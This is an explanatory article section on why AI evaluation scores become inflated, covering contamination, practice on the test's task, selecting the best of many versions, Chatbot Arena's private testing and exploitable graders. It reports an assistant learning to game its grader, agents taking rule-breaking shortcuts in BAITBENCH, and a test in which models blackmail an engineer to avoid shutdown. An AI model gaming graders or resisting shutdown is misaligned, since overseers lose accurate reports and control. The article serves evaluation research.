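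The choice of measure matters. According to Husain and Shankar, the team behind GitHub's Copilot, a programming assistant, tracked both whether users accepted its suggestions and whether they kept the code afterwards. The second measure is better because people can accept a suggestion that they later have to delete. Clerks could likewise approve a plausible but wrong entry, and nobody might notice until an audit.

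Live experiments also miss rare but serious failures. If one version overlooks a fraud once in 10,000 receipts, clerks' satisfaction over a few weeks doesn't justify ignoring a failed fraud item in the regression set. Anthropic adds that A/B tests cover only changes the company has released to users, and give little indication of why a measure changed.

The firm may not have enough receipts for an A/B test anyway. Suppose clerks accept 70% of the old version's answers and 73% of the new one's. To have an 80% chance of detecting that difference, the firm would need about 3,550 receipts for each version. At 100 receipts a week, the experiment would take well over a year.

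Pairing helps here too. Both versions could process every receipt, with the clerk seeing only one answer. That answer should be chosen at random because clerks tend to go along with whatever they see. The firm could then compare both answers with the clerk's final entry. If the versions disagree as often as they did on the test set, about ten weeks of receipts would be enough. Receipts that either version gets wrong can go into the next round of error analysis.

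## How evaluation scores become inflated

Suppose the assistant's score on the firm's 400 items rises from 70% to 85% over a year, but the clerks correct it about as often as before. Four mechanisms can produce a gain like this:

| What happened | How the firm could tell | Main defence |
|---|---|---|
| Test receipts got into the training data | Scores fall on new receipts of the same kind | Private or new items |
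| Training gave the assistant practice at the test's kind of task | The gain doesn't appear in related work | Tests of related work |
| The firm tried many versions on the same items and kept the best | The winner does worse on items that played no part in the choice | A held-out set |
| The assistant learned what the grader accepts | Clerks reject answers that the grader passed | A better grader |

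Several of these can happen at once, and the remedies differ. Hiding the items, for example, does nothing about a bad grader.

### Test items in the training data

Contamination can happen without anyone cheating, because developers collect training text from the web, where people post and discuss benchmark questions. Models have recalled SWE-bench fixes in detail, but outsiders usually can't search a leading model's training data for other benchmark material.

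Evaluators can write new items that match the old ones and see whether models score lower on them. Zhang, Da and colleagues did this for GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, in *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* (2024). Annotators at Scale AI wrote new problems in the same style, without help from a language model. Other annotators solved each problem without seeing the answer, and the researchers discarded the problem if their answer differed from the writer's. Of 2,108 drafts, 1,205 ended up in the new set, GSM1k.

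Scores could fall simply because the new problems were harder, so the researchers compared them with the old ones. People who tried to pick out the one new problem among five succeeded 21.8% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. In 15 minutes, people solved an average of 4.4 new problems or 4.1 old ones, so the new set was, if anything, slightly easier.

Some models scored up to 8 points lower on the new problems. Nearly all versions of the Phi and Mistral models did worse on them, while the leading models of the time, including GPT, Gemini and Claude, showed little or no drop. Models that assigned a higher probability to the text of the old problems tended to have larger drops, which suggests that their training data included some of it.

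Even the models with inflated scores could do some arithmetic. Phi-2 lost 6 points but still solved more than half of the new problems. Mistral Large's score hardly dropped, unlike those of the smaller Mistral models. Zhang and colleagues doubt that Mistral cleaned the data for only its largest model. They think it more likely that a strong enough model learns to solve such problems whether or not the test was in its training data.

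This method needs many items to detect small drops in score. If a model scores about 80% on two independent sets of 1,205 problems, the 95% margin on the difference is about 3 points. GSM1k could therefore easily detect a drop of 8 points but not one of 2. Epoch AI's later comparison of held-out and shared FrontierMath problems had the same limitation, with far fewer problems.

### Reworded items

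New items can also fail to reveal a subtler kind of contamination, in which training examples have the same content as a test item in different words. *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization* (2026) searched for such examples in a sample of the training data of Olmo 3, a language model whose training data is public. It found at least one for every problem in MBPP, a set of short Python tasks, and for 76% of a set of programming-contest problems. One training dataset also contained 70% of ZebraLogic, a set of logic puzzles, word for word.

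The MBPP result is less serious than it sounds. One MBPP problem asks for a function that turns a list of lists into a single list. Programmers have written that function many times, and a model that learned it from their code has learned something useful.

The researchers also trained Olmo 3 on copies of half the items in each benchmark. They then tested it on both halves and on a related benchmark. Here are some of the results, in percent:

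| Training material | Before | Copied half | Other half | Related benchmark, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MuSR, reworked copies | 66.0 | 85.8 | 86.2 | 28.3 → 29.3 |
| ZebraLogic, exact copies | 36.9 | 48.4 | 43.4 | 50.1 → 49.5 |
| MBPP, exact copies | 46.4 | 63.0 | 48.8 | 55.3 → 49.2 |
| MBPP, reworked copies | 46.4 | 55.1 | 53.6 | 55.3 → 67.0 |

MuSR consists of long reasoning problems, such as murder mysteries. Training a model on copies of half of them raised its score on the other half by 20 points but hardly changed its score on a related benchmark of detective puzzles, which showed that the gain was narrow. A contamination check using newly written MuSR problems would probably have missed this, because the model would have done well on those too.

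Training on exact copies of MBPP problems helped mainly with those problems, which looks like memorisation. Training on reworked copies helped less with them but raised the score on a related benchmark by nearly 12 points, so the model seems to have learned some programming.

*Soft Contamination* also describes an experiment in which the researchers replaced 5% of 10,000 ordinary training examples with reworked MuSR problems. Scores rose by 13 to 19 points on MuSR problems that had no reworked copies in the training data. But the researchers based the 5% share on how common equivalents of MBPP problems are, and their search had found no equivalents of MuSR problems. The experiment is good evidence that a small share of such examples can raise scores, but it is not evidence that published MuSR scores are 13 points too high.

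Developers can search their training data for test items before training. *Scaling Agentic Data for Long-Horizon Terminal Intelligence* (2026) compares 1,535 training tasks with 3,251 test items from 12 groups of benchmarks. The comparison looks for identical passages, then near-duplicates, then tasks with the same meaning. The last step is necessary because, as *BAITBENCH* (2026) notes, a paraphrased item can get past a filter that looks only for matching text. Buyers can check the result only if the training data are public.

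### Practice at the test's kind of task

A model can also improve on a test without being trained on its items or equivalent ones. *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence* (Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt, 2025) calls this "training on the test task". For example, a developer might add thousands of multiple-choice questions to the training data, or choose the mix of data that gives the best benchmark scores.

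They compared 56 openly available models on GSM8K and on MMLU, a large multiple-choice test of knowledge. Bigger models with more training usually score higher, so the researchers separated that effect from the effect of a model's age:

accuracy = α × max(0, log C − c) + θN + r

Here C is the computing power used in training, c is the point at which models start to do better than guessing, and r is the accuracy from guessing. N is 1 for models trained after November 2023 and 0 for older ones, so θ is the newer models' lead at equal computing power.

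They then gave every model the same extra training before testing it again. For MMLU this was about 100,000 multiple-choice questions from other tests, and for GSM8K about 600,000 mathematics examples. The newer models' lead almost disappeared. To check the explanation, they also recreated the lead by giving this training to older models and comparing them with the same models without it:

| Lead, in percentage points | MMLU | GSM8K |
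|---|---|---|
| Newer models over older ones | 7.3 | 19.1 |
| The same, after equal practice | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Older models with practice over the same models without | 8.6 | 22.3 |
| The same, after equal practice | 0.6 | 0.6 |

Two more benchmarks, ARC and HellaSwag, help to rule out memorisation as the main cause. The usual scoring method for both checks which answer the model assigns the highest probability as a continuation of the text. Newer models had no significant lead under this method, but they had a large one when the researchers presented the same questions with a list of options, as in MMLU. The newer models had evidently become better at multiple-choice tests.

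This is strong evidence that practice explained most of the gap between these models, which have at most 70 billion parameters and date from 2024 or earlier. The newer models' advantage is still useful. A school that wants help with arithmetic problems will be better off with a model that can already solve them than with one that would first need training on 600,000 examples.

Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues regard training on the test task as acceptable, or at least unavoidable. The firm in the example should train its assistant on receipts, since processing them is the assistant's job. The score becomes misleading when someone treats it as evidence of a broader skill, such as bookkeeping in general, or uses it to compare the assistant with a model that has had no practice. To make the comparison fair, the firm can first give both models the same practice, although this is expensive and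 requires access to both models' training.

Anthropic's work on unwanted behaviour includes a clear example of narrow improvement. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes a test that puts a model in fictional dilemmas, such as whether to blackmail an engineer to avoid being shut down. Training Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 similar dilemmas in which the assistant behaved well reduced its rate of misbehaviour on the test from 22% to 15%. The rate fell to about 3% when the training answers also explained the ethical reasons, and to about 1% with a larger set of these answers.

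Training on dilemmas like those in the blackmail test didn't reduce misbehaviour in separate automated audits, which covered other situations. Claude Sonnet 4.5, whose real training included such dilemmas, almost never resorted to blackmail in the test, so a developer who looked only at that result would have thought the problem solved. But in situations unlike its training, it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which hadn't been trained on such dilemmas.

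A very different kind of training, on conversations in which the model advised a user facing a dilemma, worked better. Three million tokens of these conversations improved the test score as much as 85 million tokens of test-like dilemmas, and the model also did better in the audits. Kutasov and colleagues still consider direct training sensible for a narrow fault, such as one known trick for bypassing a model's safeguards. They advise against it when the test covers only a sample of a wider problem, because the test stops detecting the problem before the training has fixed it.

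### Keeping the best of many versions

If a developer tests enough versions of a model, the highest score can be inflated by luck alone. Suppose the developer tests 20 versions of an assistant on 500 items, and each version has a true success rate of 80%. The standard error of each score is √(0.8 × 0.2/500), or 1.8 percentage points. If the errors are independent, the highest of the 20 scores will on average be about 1.87 standard errors, or 3.3 points, above the true rate.

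Versions of one assistant usually make many of the same mistakes, and this makes the effect smaller. If the errors in their scores have a correlation of ρ, the inflation shrinks by a factor of √(1 − ρ). Two unrelated models that are each right 80% of the time would both pass or both fail on 68% of the items. If two versions do so on 92%, ρ is 0.75 and the inflation is half as large:

| Versions tried | Inflation if errors are independent | Inflation if versions agree on 92% of items |
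|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.0 points | 0.5 points |
| 5 | 2.1 | 1.0 |
| 20 | 3.3 | 1.7 |
| 100 | 4.5 | 2.2 |

Choosing the best version is still sensible. If the true success rates also varied, with a standard deviation of 1.8 points, the best of 20 independent scores would be about 4.7 points above the average, and about half of that gap would be a real difference in success rate. The firm should keep the winner but test it on new items before announcing how good it is.

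Inflation can be much worse if each new version depends on the scores of earlier ones. Blum and Hardt (2015) show this in *The Ladder* with an attack on machine-learning competition leaderboards. An attacker submits many random answer sheets, keeps those that score above half, and combines them by majority vote. With 500 yes-or-no items and 500 random sheets, the combined sheet would score about 71% on those items but about 50% on any others.

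Honest researchers can inflate scores in the same way. In *The reusable holdout* (*Science*, 2015), Dwork, Feldman and colleagues simulated an analyst looking for patterns in records with random labels, 10,000 for training and 10,000 held out. The analyst picked 500 variables that seemed to predict the labels in both sets, then combined them. The combined model had 63% accuracy on the held-out set, although no method could do better than 50% on new data.

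### The Ladder and the reusable held-out set

Blum and Hardt designed the Ladder to limit what competitors can learn from their scores. It keeps a record of the best score so far and has a fixed step, say 1 point. For each new version:

1. The program scores the version on the hidden items.
2. If the score beats the record by more than one step, the program rounds it to the nearest step, publishes it and makes it the new record.
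3. Otherwise, the program publishes the old record again.

If the record is 80%, a version that scores 79.2% and one that scores 80.8% both get the reply "80%". The developer can't tell which did better, and so gains nothing from chasing small fluctuations. A version that scores 82.2% gets "82%".

With exact scores, the worst possible error grows as the square root of the number of submissions. With the Ladder, it grows at most as the cube root of the logarithm of that number. Going from 100 submissions to 10,000 would therefore multiply the worst possible error with exact scores by 10, and the upper limit on the Ladder's error by about 1.3.

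In another version of the Ladder, the step adjusts automatically, and a new score must beat the record by one standard error of the item-by-item difference. This version would have published the firm's earlier gain of 3 points, which had a standard error of 1.7. The rule is looser than the usual requirement that the 95% interval exclude zero, which that gain didn't meet.

Blum and Hardt applied this version to 1,785 submissions from a real contest on Kaggle, a website that hosts machine-learning competitions. The ranking hardly changed, but the contest had little inflation to remove. The Ladder also works less well if someone can open several accounts. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) shows that the number of items needed for a given accuracy grows in proportion to the number of accounts.

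Dwork and colleagues propose a reusable held-out set, which can be used to answer more kinds of question. The analyst can examine an open data set freely but can query the held-out set only through a program called Thresholdout. When the analyst asks about a result, the program calculates it on both sets. If the two values differ by less than a threshold, it returns the value from the open set, which the analyst could have calculated anyway. If they differ by more, it returns the held-out value with a little random noise added.

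Suppose the threshold is 4 points. If a version scores 84% on the open items and 82% on the held-out ones, the program reports 84%. If it scores 84% and 75%, the program reports roughly 75%. The program also adds noise to the threshold so that no single held-out item affects the reported score much. In the experiment with random labels, this prevented the false result of 63%.

The protection eventually runs out. The number of safe uses grows roughly as the square of the number of held-out items, according to Hardt's 2015 blog post *The reusable holdout*. *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (2015) explains that before the reusable holdout, the only known safe approach was to collect a new held-out set whenever earlier checks had influenced the analysis.

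Both methods suit the company benchmarks that Hardt mentions, where engineers test change after change on the same data. They are less helpful to the firm. On 100 held-out receipts, an 80% score has a margin of error of about 8 points even before the program adds noise. The Ladder would also hide the scores of versions that fail to beat the record, which an engineer may need to work out what went wrong.

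### Chatbot Arena and its critics

Chatbot Arena is a public leaderboard where people enter a prompt, see answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. A statistical model turns the votes into scores, and a model with a 100-point lead over another wins about 64% of the time. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan et al., 2025) found that some companies privately tested many versions of their models there and published the score of only the one they released. Meta tested 27 versions in the run-up to the Llama 4 release.

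Several of the researchers work for Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard. In a small experiment, they submitted two identical copies of a Cohere model. One scored 1,052 and the other 1,069, and four other models ranked between them. They also submitted two different versions of a larger model, which scored 1,059 and 1,097.

LMArena, which runs the leaderboard, disagreed. *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* points out that the two identical copies' margins of error overlap, so the difference is ordinary noise. That is true, but a company that publishes only its highest score benefits from this noise. The margins were about 21 points either way, which implies a standard error of about 11. With independent errors of that size, the best of 27 equally good versions would score about 21 points too high.

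LMArena argues more convincingly that the inflation shrinks as votes keep coming in. If a company chooses its winner from 3,000 votes and the model then receives another 3,000, half of the lucky advantage disappears. LMArena estimates the inflation at about 11 points after 50 tests with 3,000 votes, falling towards zero with further votes. *The Leaderboard Illusion* reports larger simulated gains, but they are hard to rely on. It gives about 100 points for 10 versions in one passage and about 50 points for 20 in another. LMArena also objects that the size of the gains depends on an arbitrary assumption about how much the versions vary.

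Even with new votes, private testing still gives an advantage, because a company with more versions to choose from is more likely to find one that suits Arena's voters. Arena's operators see this as a benefit because it helps developers "optimize for millions of people's preferences", The Decoder reports. Simon Willison, a software developer who writes about AI, replied that secret tests also deprive the public of useful information about how companies' other versions performed.

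Singh and colleagues also found that raising the share of Arena data in a model's fine-tuning from none to 70% increased its win rate on Arena-Hard from 23.5% to 49.9%, with little benefit on other tasks. LMArena replies that Arena-Hard uses 500 fixed prompts and a language model as judge, so the result doesn't show what would happen with human voters. The objection is fair, but the experiment still illustrates how training for one kind of test can raise scores on it without helping much elsewhere.

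Singh and colleagues recommend publishing every score and allowing each company about three private versions at a time. LMArena didn't accept a ban on withholding scores. It promised instead that if a developer tested more than 10 versions at once, it would mark the model's score as provisional until the model had received 2,000 new votes. The new votes would correct for much of the luck in a high score, but developers could still withhold other scores.

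### How much harm does reuse do?

Reusing test items has often done much less damage than the theory allows. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) built new test sets for ImageNet and CIFAR-10, two image-recognition benchmarks that researchers had been using for almost ten years. They followed the original procedures as closely as they could. Accuracy fell by 11 to 14 percentage points on ImageNet and by 3 to 15 on CIFAR-10, but the models' ranking stayed almost the same.

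Recht and colleagues divide such a fall into three parts: tuning to the old items, systematic differences between the two sets, and random error. Random error was too small to explain it. If tuning were the cause, later models should have lost more, because their developers had had longer to adapt to the test. They lost slightly less. On ImageNet, the relationship was

new accuracy = 1.11 × old accuracy − 20.2

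so models with 75% and 80% on the old set would get about 63.1% and 68.6% on the new one, and the gap between them would grow from 5 points to about 5.6. The most likely explanation is that the new images were slightly harder. When the researchers chose only the easiest of the new images, accuracy returned almost to its old level.

*A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* (Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues, 2019) looked at 120 Kaggle competitions. Kaggle shows competitors their scores on one part of the test data and uses the other part only for the final ranking. A large difference between the two scores would suggest that competitors had tuned their entries to the first part. Even among the best entries, the difference was usually less than 1 percentage point. Most of the competitions with larger differences had very small test sets or had split the data non-randomly.

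Reusing a test set inflates scores less when the models are similar. *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse* (Mania, Miller and colleagues, 2019) compared 66 ImageNet models. On average, two models were both right or both wrong on 85% of the images, compared with the 62% expected if their mistakes were independent. *The advantages of multiple classes for reducing overfitting from test set reuse* (Feldman, Frostig and Hardt, 2019) shows that the worst possible inflation also shrinks as the number of possible answers grows, because random guesses then reveal less about the right answers.

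Some of this should carry over to language models. Versions of one model make similar mistakes. A written answer can also take far more forms than a choice between two labels, so an attacker who submits random essays won't learn much from their scores.

But language-model evaluations are often much smaller than ImageNet, which has 50,000 test images. According to Mania and colleagues, that is enough to test more than 250,000 models chosen in advance, with every score probably within 1 point of the model's true accuracy. A single score of 80% on 500 items has a margin of error of 3.5 points. Many evaluation sets are closer in size to the exceptions that Roelofs and colleagues found, one of which had 209 items in each part.

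Competitors on Kaggle also received a fixed set of training data and couldn't see the test answers. Language models learn from the web, where the test questions and answers may be available, and their developers can add as much practice material as they like. The 2019 studies are therefore reassuring about repeated testing but provide little evidence about contamination or practice. GSM1k, a closer comparison, found large drops in score for some model families and almost none for others, a difference that can change how models rank.

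### Answers that satisfy the grader

A model can also get a higher score by exploiting the grader's errors. Suppose the firm's assistant picks the right entry for 70% of receipts. Its automated grader wrongly fails 10% of the right answers and wrongly passes 20% of the wrong ones, so the measured score is 63 + 6 = 69%. The firm then uses this grader to train the assistant. The assistant still picks the right entry for 70% of receipts, but it learns to add a confident explanation, and the grader now passes half of the wrong answers. The score rises to 63 + 15 = 78%.

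The clerks could detect this by checking a sample of the answers that passed. The share of passes that were wrong rose from 9% (6 of every 69) before the training to 19% (15 of every 78) afterwards. If they checked only the failures, they would find nothing unusual.

Researchers can also offer a shortcut deliberately. *BAITBENCH* measures how agents behave when a machine-learning task contains an optional shortcut to a better score. It distinguishes several ways that information about the test can leak in such tasks. Related records may appear in both the training and test data, some test records may be near-copies of training records, or an agent may repeatedly query the same held-out set.

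Even a few runs that take a shortcut can matter a lot if someone keeps only the best result. In the flight-delay experiment, for example, the top-scoring runs had all broken the rules. An evaluator who knows about a shortcut can block it and test again, as Cursor did when it cut off access to the published fixes.

Closing one loophole may leave others open. Developers can check for these with a separate grader that is never used in training, preferably one that works differently, such as a clerk or a program that compares the result with the ledger. If the training grader's scores rise and the separate grader's don't, the assistant has probably learned to exploit the training grader.

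### What the defences cost

The common ways of protecting test items cost different things:

| Defence | What it helps with | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Private items | Contamination | Outsiders can't check the items |
| New items with known dates | Contamination and selection | Continual writing and checking |
| Limited queries | Selection | Less information for developers |
| Rotation | Contamination and selection | Scores from different years aren't comparable |

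None of them prevents practice at the test's kind of task, as the MuSR result suggests, and none of them repairs a grader.

**Private items** cost little extra at first, but mistakes in them can go uncorrected for longer, as happened with FrontierMath. They are also not fully private, because an evaluator has to send the questions to a company's servers to test its closed models. Zhang and colleagues kept spare problems for GSM1k in case the others leaked that way. They also promised to publish the set by June 2025, or earlier if three independently developed open models reached 95%. A deadline like this limits how long outsiders must wait to check the items for mistakes.

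**New items** need dates later than the model's training data, and someone has to check that they are as hard as the old ones. GSM1k includes only 57% of the items drafted for it. To have an 80% chance of detecting that an old score was inflated by 3.3 points, the firm would need about 2,300 old items and 2,300 new ones. But it doesn't have to prove inflation, because the 100 receipts it set aside can give an unbiased estimate of the winner's true success rate, with a margin of about 8 points.

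**Limiting queries** costs almost no money. The firm could use those 100 receipts only once every three months. Kaggle limits how often people can submit and slightly rounds their scores, but Blum and Hardt show that rounding gives little protection unless it is quite coarse. Scores on a 500-item test would have to be rounded to roughly the nearest 4 or 5 points, which would hide most real improvements. Roelofs and colleagues doubt that limits on reuse make much difference in ordinary work, but for a test set of a few hundred items, a limit is worth the small expense.

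**Rotation** spreads the cost of new items over several years, but scores from different years can't be compared directly, as with CursorBench's refreshes. If the assistant scored 85% on last year's set and scores 80% on this year's, it may have become worse, the new items may be harder, or the old score may have been inflated. The firm can still measure the change by saving last year's version of the assistant and running it on the new items too. If the old version scores 74% on them, the new one is about 6 points better, even if the 85% was inflated.
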